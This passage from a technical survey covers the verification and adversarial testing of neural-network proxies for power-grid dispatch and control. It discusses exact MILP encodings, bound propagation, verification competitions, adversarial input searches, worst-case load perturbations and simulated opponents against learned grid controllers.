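Any tested input gives a lower bound on v*, since the worst case is at least as bad as that input. Random sampling and local searches for bad inputs, such as the one in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026), both give lower bounds. A proof gives an upper bound that holds for every input in the range. If the two bounds are equal, the verifier has found v* exactly.

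### Encoding a network exactly

Most of the networks in question consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z). A single unit is enough for the one-line grid if its demand d varies from 60 to 100 MW. The optimal output of the cheap generator is d up to 80 MW and 80 MW after that, or d − max(0, d − 80). Suppose that training produces a weight of 0.8 where it should be 1:

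g = d − 0.8 max(0, d − 80).

At d = 100 this gives the 84 MW of the earlier example. To prove that nothing worse can happen, write z for d − 80, which runs from −20 to 20, and y for the unit's output. A variable b, which may only be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is off or on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 20b, y ≤ z + 20(1 − b).

When b = 0, the unit is off and these conditions force y to be 0. When b = 1, the unit is on and they force y to equal z. The overload, g − 80 = z − 0.8y, is at most 0 in the first case and at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 MW in the second. These are the only cases, so v* is 4 MW.

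A real network needs one such variable for every unit. The line flows in the DC model are also linear, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, but a solver can skip most of them by using branch and bound. The solver fixes one variable at a time and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound on the violation in that branch. It drops the branch if this bound is below a violation it has already found.

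According to *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis brought this encoding to power systems by applying it to networks that label an operating point as stable or unstable. They used it to prove that a label held over a whole region and to find inputs that a network mislabelled.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) then extended the method to DC-OPF proxies for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. Each neural network had three layers of 50 units, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, while the worst case was 510.8 MW, about 33 times as large. The worst breach of a generator limit was 998 MW (23.5% of the grid's maximum demand), compared with 149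 MW in the samples. Across all the grids, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the worst sampled case. For the 57-bus grid, however, the solver proved that no input in the range could overload a line.

These figures are stronger than upper bounds, because the solver ran to completion and returned the input that causes each violation. However, to save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that had stayed on or stayed off in all sampled cases, more than half of the total. Unless a separate proof shows that no input can flip those units, the guarantee strictly speaking does not cover the inputs that would.

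The worst inputs lay at the edges of the range, as in the one-line example, where the overload peaks at d = 100. Random samples seldom reach the corners of a range with 99 dimensions, which helps explain why sampling missed so much. The location of the worst inputs also suggests training on a wider range than the one in use. On three grids, cutting eight percentage points from each end of the verified range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

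Bounding the cost gap is harder because the optimum changes with the input. Venzke and colleagues added the conditions that define the optimum to the program and solved it for grids of up to 118 buses, but the 162-bus and 300-bus problems were unfinished after three hours. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a 1,354-bus grid, allowing a commercial solver six hours per problem. They note that a wider range of loads makes the problem harder.

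### Guarantees for AC power flow

The AC equations multiply voltages together, so the program is no longer linear. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier attempt to bound the line overloads of an AC-OPF proxy on a 39-bus grid, where the solver had not finished after five hours. They studied a narrower problem, using a surrogate that predicts power injections and line currents from voltages, and asked how far a given prediction can lie from the true equations. Their neural networks had 25 to 100 ReLU units, for grids of 14 to 200 buses, and loads could vary by 50% in either direction.

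Their method first relaxes the problem by enlarging the set of allowed solutions until the problem becomes convex. The enlarged set still contains every real solution, so its maximum is a valid upper bound, though usually a very loose one. Multiplying pairs of the original constraints gives further conditions that rule out many spurious solutions but no real ones. The 14-bus problem has 398 linear constraints and so 158,404 (398²) such products, far too many to impose at once. The method imposes the few that the current solution violates most, solves again and repeats. In one run, adding 32 conditions over four rounds led the solution to satisfy 2,500 others it had violated. Each round produces a valid upper bound that is no higher than the previous one.

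In the same time, the commercial solver Gurobi produced ceilings for active power injections that were on average 10 times higher on the 14-bus grid and 949 times higher on the 200-bus grid. For reactive injections on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi did slightly better. These ratios compare one ceiling with another, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately leave aside how large the ceilings were. The results are therefore evidence that the method is better, but they don't show that the surrogate is accurate enough to use. The method was also slow. A 200-bus run took about 40 minutes to bound one of the surrogate's 1,090 outputs, so bounding all of them in turn would take about a month.

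### Bound propagation and binary search

Bound propagation carries upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. This is faster than finding the exact maximum with a solver, but it gives only an upper bound on that maximum. Giraud and colleagues use CROWN, a family of such methods that bounds each unit's activation function between two straight lines and combines the lines into a linear bound on the network's output. A simple formula then gives the maximum of that linear bound over a box of inputs.

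In the one-line grid, the overload is z − 0.8y, so an upper bound on the overload requires a lower bound on y. The bound y ≥ sz is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 1 gives the true maximum overload of 4 MW, while s = 0 gives an upper bound of 20 MW. Basic CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, and α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent. In a network with hundreds of units, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum, because the same slopes must be used across the whole range.

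A further version, β-CROWN, closes the gap by branch and bound, splitting a unit's range at z = 0 and treating the two halves separately. In the example, the unit is off in one half, where the overload is at most 0, and on in the other, where it is at most 4 MW. The split removes the error that the slope of 0 caused. GenBaB does the same for other nonlinear functions, including the products in AC power flow. Splitting would settle every question given unlimited time, but the number of pieces can double with each split.

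These verifiers check whether a given limit holds, such as whether the overload always stays below 10 MW. Giraud and colleagues use them to estimate the worst-case overload by binary search between a lower value L and an upper value U. Suppose L starts at 0 MW and U at 20 MW. The verifier proves that the overload never exceeds 10 MW, and then that it never exceeds 5 MW, so U falls to 10 and then to 5. It refutes 2.5 MW by producing an input, d = 100, with an overload of 4 MW, so L rises to 4. The next threshold is 4.5 MW. If the verifier proves it, U falls to 4.5. If the verifier runs out of time, the procedure raises L to 4.5 and leaves U at 5.

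The certified bound is the final value of U, which is always proven. After a time-out, however, L no longer corresponds to any input that the verifier found. The search can therefore end with L and U close together while the true worst case is far below both.

An annual competition measures how many properties such tools can prove or refute. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 89.9% of the properties in a benchmark of AC-OPF proxies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 98.6%, with 62 properties proved and 6 refuted. Each property covers only disturbances around one load profile with a known feasible solution, so proving it does not give a guarantee over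 the whole operating range. The benchmark's designers had also adjusted the disturbances and thresholds until a simple gradient search found no violation, so the six refutations are failures that such a search missed.

Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or left out a counter-example that the rules required. The winner did so once, and an unfinished newcomer did so 955 times. Rounding is another difficulty, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network runs on rounded numbers. A result very close to a limit may also change from one machine to another. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

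### Training for a lower worst case

Giraud and colleagues applied these tools to AC-OPF proxies for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid, they generated 55,000 load scenarios between 60% and 100% of nominal demand and kept 5,000 for testing. They trained each of the two designs described earlier once in the ordinary way and once with what they call verification-informed training. The power network predicts generator settings and passes them to a power-flow solver, while the voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus.

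The second method computes a CROWN upper bound on each violation during training and adds the average of these bounds to the loss. Training then pushes down the worst case over the whole range, whereas an ordinary penalty acts only on the sampled cases. Giraud and colleagues penalise voltages and currents first, and add generator outputs once the ranges have narrowed. They do this because generator output depends on products of voltage and current, and the standard linear bounds on a product are loose when the ranges are wide. If two factors each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the bounds leave an uncertainty of ±0.25 at the midpoint, compared with ±0.01 if the factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

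On the test cases, every network came within 4.2% of the conventional solver's cost. The power networks ran 40 to 140 times faster than the solver, and the voltage networks 6,780 to 60,397 times faster. Verification-informed training took up to 42% longer for the voltage networks but no longer for the power networks. It also reduced accuracy on the largest grid, where the voltage network's agreement with active demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. The total active imbalance there reached 1.3%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable.

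The table gives the largest violation of a generator's active-power limit in per unit (pu), a multiple of a fixed reference value, usually 100 MW for these test grids. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for verification-informed training.

| Grid and network | Largest in 5,000 test cases (pu) | Certified bound (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.37 → 1.31 |
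| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 → 0.00 | 6.06 → 1.14 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 |
| 300 buses, power | 0.00 → 0.00 | 29.73 → 16.50 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 → 0.00 | 38.86 → 4.11 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 |

The ordinary power network for the 118-bus grid never broke a generator limit in testing, yet its certified bound was 6.06 pu, or about 606 MW on a grid with a nominal demand of 4,242 MW. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 6.06 pu. Reducing the bound to 1.14 pu rules out violations above about 114 MW, but it doesn't show that the true worst case improved fivefold. Training may have lowered the true worst case, made the network easier to bound, or both.

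The bounds are loose partly because the search had a time limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, which cut off the splitting early. The linear relaxations also add error, and the ordinary voltage network for the 793-bus grid is an extreme case, with a bound of 3,820 pu, about 29 times the grid's entire demand. When Giraud and colleagues repeated the calculation for narrower ranges of load, the power networks' bounds fell nearly to zero. The voltage networks' bounds stayed large even for ranges so narrow that the network's output can hardly change, so much of their size must come from the relaxations. Lines with very low reactance also enlarge the voltage networks' bounds. On a line of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

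Sampled and certified figures are most informative together. For the 118-bus voltage network, verification-informed training narrowed the interval containing the true worst case from 1.21–70.98 pu to 1.48–2.32 pu. An engineer can plan around the second interval, although it shows that the network does break generator limits. Giraud and colleagues correctly reply that an operator can hold a generator at its limit, but other generators then have to make up the difference, and the certificate does not cover the resulting dispatch.

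Line flows and voltages matter more, because an operator cannot set most of them directly. The power network has no certificate on line flows, since they come from an iterative solver that bound propagation cannot pass through. This gap is serious, because the network's largest line violation in the 300-bus tests was 1.20 pu after ordinary training and 1.77 pu after verification-informed training. The voltage network allows bounds on every constraint. After verification-informed training, the certified bound on its line violations was zero on the 57-bus grid, 0.61 pu on the 118-bus grid and 2.12 pu on the 793-bus grid. The certified bounds on its voltage violations ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 pu, whereas grids normally keep voltage within several hundredths of a unit of nominal. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the constraints, meaning that they computed an upper bound on the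 violation of each one, and few of those bounds are zero.

A smaller network might help, because the computation needed for branch and bound grows quickly with the number of units. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) trained a 118-bus proxy with only 50 units in each of two layers. Its cost gap was 0.05%, against 0.55% for a comparable network with 472 units per layer. However, they did not run a verifier, and the small network's largest limit violation in testing was 0.18 pu, compared with 0.006 pu for one of the wide ones. Giraud and colleagues' power network for the same grid had only 75 units per layer, but its bound was 6.06 pu until they changed the training.

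### A network that switches lines

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied a network that decides which lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfires. Switching off lines can leave customers without power, so the underlying optimisation problem is to maximise

(1 − a) × (share of demand served) − a × (share of wildfire risk from lines in service),

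where the operator chooses a between 0 and 1. Solving this takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The network imitates the solution in one pass. It takes the loads, the fire risk of each line and the value of a, and returns a probability for each line, which stays in service if the probability is at least 0.5. A conventional program then adjusts the generators so as to cut off as little demand as possible.

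The verification problem sets an attacker, who chooses the inputs, against a defender, who controls the generators:

max over inputs of (min over generator settings of demand cut off).

Loads could vary by 25% in either direction, and the risks and the parameter a could each lie between 0.25 and 0.75. To make the problem solvable, Chevalier and colleagues relaxed the AC equations, which can only make the defender's task look easier, and then searched for the worst input with a local solver. Both steps may understate the worst case but cannot overstate it, so the result is a guaranteed lower bound. Giraud and colleagues computed upper bounds, but Chevalier and colleagues give none for the demand that any of their networks might cut off.

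They trained four networks for each of three grids, the largest with 9.6 million parameters, and compared the optimised input with the worst of 100 random ones. The table shows the demand cut off after rounding each line to on or off and restoring the full AC equations, with the random result in brackets. The paper gives no unit, but the figures are consistent with per unit (pu).

| Grid | 32 units per layer | 128 units per layer | 512 units per layer | 2,048 units per layer |
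|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.89 (1.99) | 2.59 (1.72) | 2.97 (1.90) | 2.35 (2.05) |
| 24 buses | 20.79 (5.78) | 20.44 (6.37) | 20.79 (6.80) | 18.97 (7.30) |
| 118 buses | 28.18 (23.07) | 35.77 (28.88) | 39.13 (27.21) | 38.68 (27.22) |

The optimiser found a worse input in all 12 cases, taking between 1 and 31 seconds each time. If the unit is 100 MW, the highest figure for the 118-bus grid is about 3,900 MW, or roughly three-quarters of the most its loads could draw. The optimiser tended to raise active loads and lower reactive ones. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that lower reactive demand leads the neural network to switch off more lines, because the optimisation it imitates could then serve the same active load with fewer lines.

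Relaxing the AC equations introduces little error. For the network with the highest figure, the relaxed equations give 38.74 for the chosen input and the full equations give 39.13, a difference of 1%. Other inputs are a much larger source of uncertainty, because the search used line probabilities before rounding, and rounding can change the outcome a great deal. For the smallest 118-bus network, it raised the demand cut off from 10.45 to 28.18. The input that is worst before rounding may not be worst afterwards, so inputs worse than the chosen one may well exist.

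The comparison with random inputs also has weaknesses. It uses only a hundred samples, and the team replaced any that its solver could not handle, including cases in which the network had switched off many lines. More importantly, the tables omit the demand that the exact optimisation would have cut off under the same inputs. When a is high, the exact optimisation also cuts supply to reduce fire risk, so some of the loss may be due to the objective rather than the network's errors.

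### What the guarantees leave out

Each certificate applies to one neural network, one grid layout and one range of inputs. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed layout, and Giraud and colleagues' bounds for the voltage neural network assume fixed electrical properties for every line. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines. Covering the loss of any one of them would take 186 further certificates, and covering the loss of every pair would take 17,205. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bound propagation to DC-OPF with contingencies, but it bounds the optimisation problem itself, without a trained proxy.

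The guarantees do not cover inputs outside the certified range. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because DC-OPF often had no solution beyond it, but operators most need a reliable answer when the grid is overloaded. Software can at least check whether each load is within the certified range and call a conventional solver if any load falls outside it.

False data inside the range can undermine some bounds but not others. A bound on generator output holds even if the reported loads are false, because it covers every input in the range. A bound on line flows may not hold, because the verifier computes the flows from the reported loads, and the real flows will differ if the real loads do. Even the generator bound does not ensure that supply meets demand. In the earlier example of under-reported demand, a proxy within every certified limit would still leave the town short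 of power.

Corrupted training data do not invalidate a certificate, because the proof depends only on the finished network's weights. But a tampered network could favour an expensive generator without breaking any physical limit, and only a bound on the cost gap would cap the extra cost. Retraining changes the weights, so each update needs a new certificate.

All of these guarantees cover only one moment at a time. In the one-line grid, a rise in demand from 80 to 100 MW takes the local generator from 0 to 20 MW. If that generator can change its output by only 5 MW in five minutes, it cannot follow the proxy from one dispatch to the next, even though both dispatches are within every certified limit. Giraud and colleagues leave such ramping limits to future work. The problem is harder for a learned controller because its actions change its later inputs. A proof would have to cover the controller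 and the grid together through every step, and any looseness in the bounds would tend to accumulate.

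## Computer searches for inputs that cause large errors

Proofs often take too long to compute or give error bounds too loose to use, so many teams search for inputs that cause large errors. A search program starts from one grid condition and calculates how the model's error would change if each input rose or fell slightly. It then moves the inputs in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats until no small move makes the error larger. If the search finds a serious failure, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the same input and checking its output against the grid equations. The search can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that the model is sound.

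### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

Suppose a proxy for the one-line grid is exact except when demand is within half a megawatt of 90 MW, where it overloads the line by up to 10 MW. A search that starts at 70 MW stops at once because small changes in demand don't change the error. If the team starts from random demands between 60 and 100 MW, each start has a one-in-forty chance of landing in the band around 90 MW. Twenty starts therefore all miss it with probability (39/40)²⁰, or 60%, and a hundred starts still miss it 8% of the time. For a real model, the team doesn't know how wide the band is, so it can't calculate how likely its search was to miss a failure.

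In real networks, the error usually rises gradually towards its peaks, which makes them easier to find than this one. But a search that follows the slope may stop at a minor peak, called a local optimum, and miss a much higher one.

The model's design can also hide the slope. The line-switching study by Chevalier and colleagues rounds the network's probabilities to on or off before using them. A tiny change in the loads almost never flips a rounded decision, so a search on the rounded output would find no effect and stop. The team therefore ran their search on the unrounded probabilities. A tester who had searched only the rounded output might have mistaken the missing slope for robustness. Ruling out a failure requires a certified bound, such as those that Giraud and colleagues compute.

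### Searching a power-flow surrogate

In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Robert Parker searched for errors in CANOS-PF, a power-flow surrogate with about 7.5 million parameters. It is a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring buses along the grid's lines. In tests by Rivera and colleagues, it had the best average accuracy of three such networks on grids with and without outages. Parker trained a copy for a 14-bus grid on 48,600 solved cases, all with every line and generator in service.

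The first set of searches looked for the largest error at each bus:

maximise fᵢ(x) − yᵢ(x) over all x within the equipment limits.

Here f is the network's prediction, y is a solution of the AC equations for the same input x, and i indexes one quantity, either the voltage at a load bus or the reactive power at a generator. A second search at each bus minimised the same difference to find the largest error in the other direction. Parker held all loads fixed, so the search could change only the active power and voltage settings of the generators. It also had full access to the network's parameters.

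Of 28 searches, 23 converged. The largest error in reactive power was 3.7 pu, or 370 MVAr, about five times the grid's nominal reactive demand. The largest voltage error was 0.08 pu. Voltage errors tended to be larger when the network overestimated the voltage, which is more dangerous than underestimating it because it conceals a low voltage.

In the second set of searches, Parker looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network predict a voltage of at least 0.94 pu, the lower limit, when the true voltage was 0.90 pu or less. An operator using the network to screen such a case would see an acceptable voltage. Parker tried this for nine load buses and ten training cases, and 64 of the 90 searches succeeded. Most of the successful searches changed no more than two generator settings, and one changed a single generator's voltage by only 0.04 pu.

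For each training case, between three and nine of the nine searches succeeded. Parker suggests that some cases are more vulnerable than others, but the solver may have failed more often on some of them. The solver assumes smooth functions, and this network contains many ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Parker finds it surprising that 74% of all the searches converged. The 26 failures in the second set are therefore weak evidence that those buses are safe.

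Across the 87 points found, the mean squared error was 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data. This ratio of more than 2,000 overstates the difference from ordinary use, because a network normally does better on its training data than on new cases. The power mismatch was also much larger at the points found, averaging 0.3 pu, compared with an average of 0.016 pu and a maximum of 0.017 pu in the training data. A simple check on power balance would therefore have caught most of these errors. But Parker's searches did not limit the mismatch, and an adversary who knew about the check could add that limit.

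The largest errors also need checking because the AC equations can have several solutions, and the search may compare the network's output with any of them, including one at which a real grid would not settle. Re-solving each case from normal operating voltages would show whether this happened. On the other hand, Parker points out that fixing the loads narrowed the search considerably, and that letting loads and line properties vary would probably reveal larger errors.

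### Rare inputs and ordinary outages

Component outages are probably a larger weakness of Parker's surrogate, and finding it doesn't require a search. Rivera and colleagues trained CANOS-PF and two other graph networks on an intact 118-bus grid, and all three generally did poorly once one or two components were out of service. Adding single outages to the training data improved their results on both single and double outages. For one of the networks, the variety of grid layouts appeared to matter more than the number of training cases.

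Because grid layouts change many times a day, a red team with limited time should first test the model on a list of plausible outages, then search for inputs that cause large errors within the layouts the model handles well on average. A team that searches first may spend its effort on subtle errors in a model that already fails when a line goes out for maintenance.

Inputs that are rare in the training data may still be common in operation. Many of the points Parker found had generator voltages near their lower limits. The training data apparently included few such cases, and Parker proposes adding more. The grid can reach these voltages without an extreme event, since operators adjust voltage settings by a few hundredths of a unit in normal work.

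Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the worst case. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) accepts that a proxy's worst performance is often orders of magnitude worse than its average, but argues that judging whether to adopt a proxy by its worst case is too pessimistic. This argument is reasonable if bad inputs arise only by chance and the system can recognise a bad answer, but it is weaker if an adversary can choose the inputs. A primal-dual proxy can help the system recognise bad answers because it predicts a lower bound on the best possible cost along with the dispatch, so the user can see how far the dispatch's cost might be above the optimum.

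### The breaking point of conventional optimisation

Conventional solvers can fail too. Rivera and colleagues ran a standard Newton solver on test cases that included some close to the limit of solvability, starting with every voltage at its nominal value. It converged on 95.2% of cases for a 57-bus grid, 65.7% for 118 buses and 43.4% for 500 buses. A better starting point would raise these rates, and the solver was extremely accurate when it converged. Users can also see when it fails to converge, whereas a neural network always returns an answer, even if it is wrong.

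With optimal power flow, the conventional method also fails when no acceptable dispatch exists. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible*, calculated how far a grid is from that condition. Let δ be the list of changes to the loads. The problem is to

minimise Σᵢ δᵢ² such that no dispatch satisfies all the limits.

In the one-line grid, let g be the cheap generator's output and d be demand, both in MW. The line limit is g ≤ 80. If the local generator can produce up to 100 MW, its limit is d − g ≤ 100. Adding the two limits eliminates g and gives d ≤ 180, so no dispatch satisfies both once demand exceeds 180 MW. Chevalier and Wheeler use Farkas' lemma, the general form of this argument. Under the lemma, a set of linear limits has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them cancels every generator output and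 leaves a contradiction. Searching for the smallest δ and suitable weights together finds a change that is certain to leave the grid without a feasible dispatch, but a smaller one may exist.

A rule that adjusts the generators in proportion to the load changes can prove that no smaller change makes dispatch impossible. In the example, demand starts at 100 MW and changes by δ. The rule g = 40 + δ/2, with the local generator producing 60 + δ/2, respects every limit for any δ between −80 and 80. A dispatch therefore exists for every change of up to 80 MW, the breaking point that the search found. The operator never has to use this rule, which is needed only for the proof.

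The two calculations agreed to within 1% on six grids of 5 to 60 buses, usually in a fraction of a second. When the commercial solver Gurobi worked on the search problem alone, it found the right answer on five of those grids but could not prove it, and after 30 minutes it still could not rule out an arbitrarily small change.

On the 118-bus grid, the smallest known harmful change had a squared size of 0.580, while the proof covered changes up to 0.409. If the figures are in per unit, as they appear to be, the true minimum lies between 64 and 76 MW, measured as the square root of the summed squares. Gurobi also proved that no rule of this proportional kind could cover more than 0.409. Closing the gap would therefore require finding a smaller harmful change or using a different kind of proof.

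Measured this way, a change spread over many loads is smaller than the same total change concentrated in a few. Suppose a grid has s megawatts of spare generation and n loads. The smallest change that uses up the spare generation raises each load by s/n, which gives a squared size of s²/n. The 24-bus test grid has 3,405 MW of generation, 2,850 MW of demand and 17 loads, so the formula gives 555²/17, or 1.81 in per unit, which matches the figure Chevalier and Wheeler report. The smallest harmful change there appears to be a rise of about 33 MW at every load, which exhausts the generators. On the 57-bus grid the result is less obvious. Some loads rise slightly while others fall, and the network can no longer deliver the power. An adversary who controls a few large loads would need a different measure of size, and Chevalier and Wheeler note that their method can weight the loads differently.

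A red team can use these breaking points as a baseline for judging a proxy's failures. The single-unit proxy of the previous section overloads the line when demand exceeds 80 MW, although an acceptable dispatch exists up to 180 MW. Failures between 80 and 180 MW are therefore errors in the proxy. Above 180 MW no acceptable dispatch exists, so the proxy could at best give a warning.

The baseline is harder to obtain on real grids. Chevalier and Wheeler expect their method to scale poorly to networks with many thousands of buses. It also uses the DC equations, so voltage limits may make a grid fail sooner than the method predicts. Anderson, Zhou and Low (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity of DC Optimal Power Flow Problems*, showed that finding the largest response of the optimal dispatch to a change in load is computationally intractable for general networks. A tester who sees a proxy's dispatch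 jump after a small change in load therefore cannot assume that the conventional solution would have stayed the same.

### Outages chosen to defeat a dispatch

Some researchers use the search to improve the dispatch as well as to test it. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) borrows its approach from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on disturbed inputs chosen to make it fail. The program has no neural network. It alternates between searching for the most damaging set of outages and adjusting the generators to cope with it.

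They applied it to a 4,622-bus grid with 6,133 possible single outages, which combine into more than 38 billion sets of three, too many to check one by one. They let each outage be partial, with a value between 0 and 1, and limited the sum of the values to three. The attacker can then use gradients to search a continuous range, and each step takes about the same time whether the limit is one outage or three. The calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop.

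The team then used a commercial power-flow program to test the dispatch on randomly chosen outages. They also tested a dispatch from ordinary OPF and one from PowerModels, an open-source solver that protects against single outages.

| Simultaneous outages | Scenarios tested | Violations, ordinary OPF | Violations, PowerModels | Violations, Donti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
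| Two | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
| Three | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The attacker–defender method did best in every row, though only narrowly for single outages. PowerModels did worse than ordinary OPF on triple outages, so protection against one kind of failure does not necessarily extend to another. Even the best dispatch failed in 0.26% of the triple outages tested, which would amount to about 100 million triple outages in total if the sample is representative. Of its 1,122 violations, 191 occurred in scenarios that ordinary OPF had survived, so a test that only replayed ordinary OPF's failures would have missed them.

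Donti and colleagues acknowledge that their method's success probably depends heavily on the strength of the attacks it finds, and that nobody can check a dispatch on a grid this large against every possible outage.

### False confidence from a weak attacker

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, showed what happens when the attacker is too weak. They set up a similar contest on 14-bus and 57-bus grids. The attacker's score for an outage y against a dispatch x was

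S(x, y) + log p(y),

where S combines generation cost with a heavy penalty for broken limits, and p(y) is the probability of the outage. The second term discourages far-fetched attacks. If each line independently has a 5% chance of failing, for instance, every further lost line lowers the score by about 2.9, so it must add at least that much severity to be worth including.

The attacker kept ten outages and used gradients to make each one more damaging, while the defender adjusted the dispatch to cope with all ten. The search ended with a dispatch that handled every one of them at the same low cost. Dawson and Fan then tried a million random outages. On the 14-bus grid, 17.7% were worse than anything the attacker had predicted, so an operator who relied on the search would have wrongly believed the grid secure. The attacker had stopped at local optima, and the defender had fitted the dispatch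 to those ten outages.

The remedy replaces the climb with random sampling guided by the slope. The function U(x) = x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x² illustrates the difference. It has a shallow valley at x = −0.544, where U is about −0.13, and a deeper one at x = 0.919, where U is about −0.52. A program that starts on the left and only moves downhill stops in the shallow valley. The sampler also tends to move downhill, but it adds a random step each time and accepts or rejects the result so that it visits each point with probability proportional to e^(−U). The random steps carry it between the valleys, and the floor of the deeper one is about 1.5 times as likely as that of the shallow one. For outages, the probability is proportional to p(y)e^S, so the attacker collects a varied set of severe and plausible failures. The defender also chooses its dispatch by sampling.

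With this method, none of the million random outages was worse than the worst one predicted. The 14-bus dispatch also broke limits less often, by a factor of nine for single outages, seven for double and triple outages, and eleven for quadruple outages. This reduction is the stronger evidence, because an attacker could achieve the first result just by including one extremely severe outage in its list. The safer dispatch cost more on average.

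A million random trials produced no worse outage, which implies that the rate of worse outages is below about 3 in a million, but only for outages drawn the same way. Dawson and Fan tested only small grids and did not rerun the 4,622-bus case that Donti and colleagues studied. Their method took 142 seconds on the 14-bus grid and 1,438 seconds, or about 24 minutes, on the 57-bus grid. The longer time is too slow for a five-minute dispatch cycle but practical for testing a method before anyone installs it.

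## Simulated disturbance of learned controllers

Each action a learned controller takes changes the grid it acts on next, so its later actions can compound a mistake or correct it. Testers therefore have to follow the controller through a whole sequence of decisions.

Both outcomes can occur in the one-line grid. The line carries 80 MW, its limit, and the local generator supplies the other 20 MW. Suppose a controller can change the local generator's output by 5 MW every five minutes, while the cheap generator automatically covers the rest of the town's 100 MW. A false reading then shows demand of 80 MW, which the line could carry alone, so the controller starts to turn the local generator down. If the false reading lasts one step, the line carries 85 MW for five minutes and the controller corrects the mistake at the next step. If it lasts four steps, the flow climbs to 100 MW and takes another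 four steps to return to 80 MW, so 20 minutes of false data cause 35 minutes of overload. If protection equipment disconnects the line after 15 minutes of overload, the line trips while the false data are still arriving, and the town loses 95 MW. The controller's first mistake is the same in all three cases, so a test of single decisions could not distinguish them.

### Early tests with simulated opponents

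In the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, one early version of the simulated opponent disconnected lines at random, and another favoured the lines carrying the most power. Researchers still use such opponents. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, includes one in its hardest test setting, a 118-bus grid.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed rule with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning to lower the controller's reward. In the main test, the opponent had full access to the controller's parameters, but it could disconnect only about a sixth of the lines and had to wait roughly four hours between attacks. The team also barred it from disconnecting lines whose loss would immediately black out the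 grid.

The targets were the winners of two contests held in 2020, each on its own grid of 36 substations. A full run lasted 864 steps, or three days. The first winner survived 738 steps on average without an opponent, 55 against the random one and 35 against the learned one. The second survived 864, 104 and 7 steps in the same three conditions. Random line losses caused nearly all of the first controller's drop in survival time, so its main weakness was to ordinary outages, and a red team could have found it without a learned opponent. The second controller failed much sooner against the learned opponent than against the random one.

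An opponent trained against one controller also disrupted others. The opponent trained against the first winner cut the survival of a third-placed contestant from 451 steps to 98, without access to that controller's parameters. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence. A contest ranking is also a poor guide to robustness, since the third-placed controller did much worse than the winner on an undisturbed grid but lasted about five times as long under this attack.

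These opponents change the grid itself, and losing a line makes it harder for any controller to operate. Pan and colleagues did not run a conventional controller against the same opponents, so their figures do not show how much of the damage a better method could have avoided.

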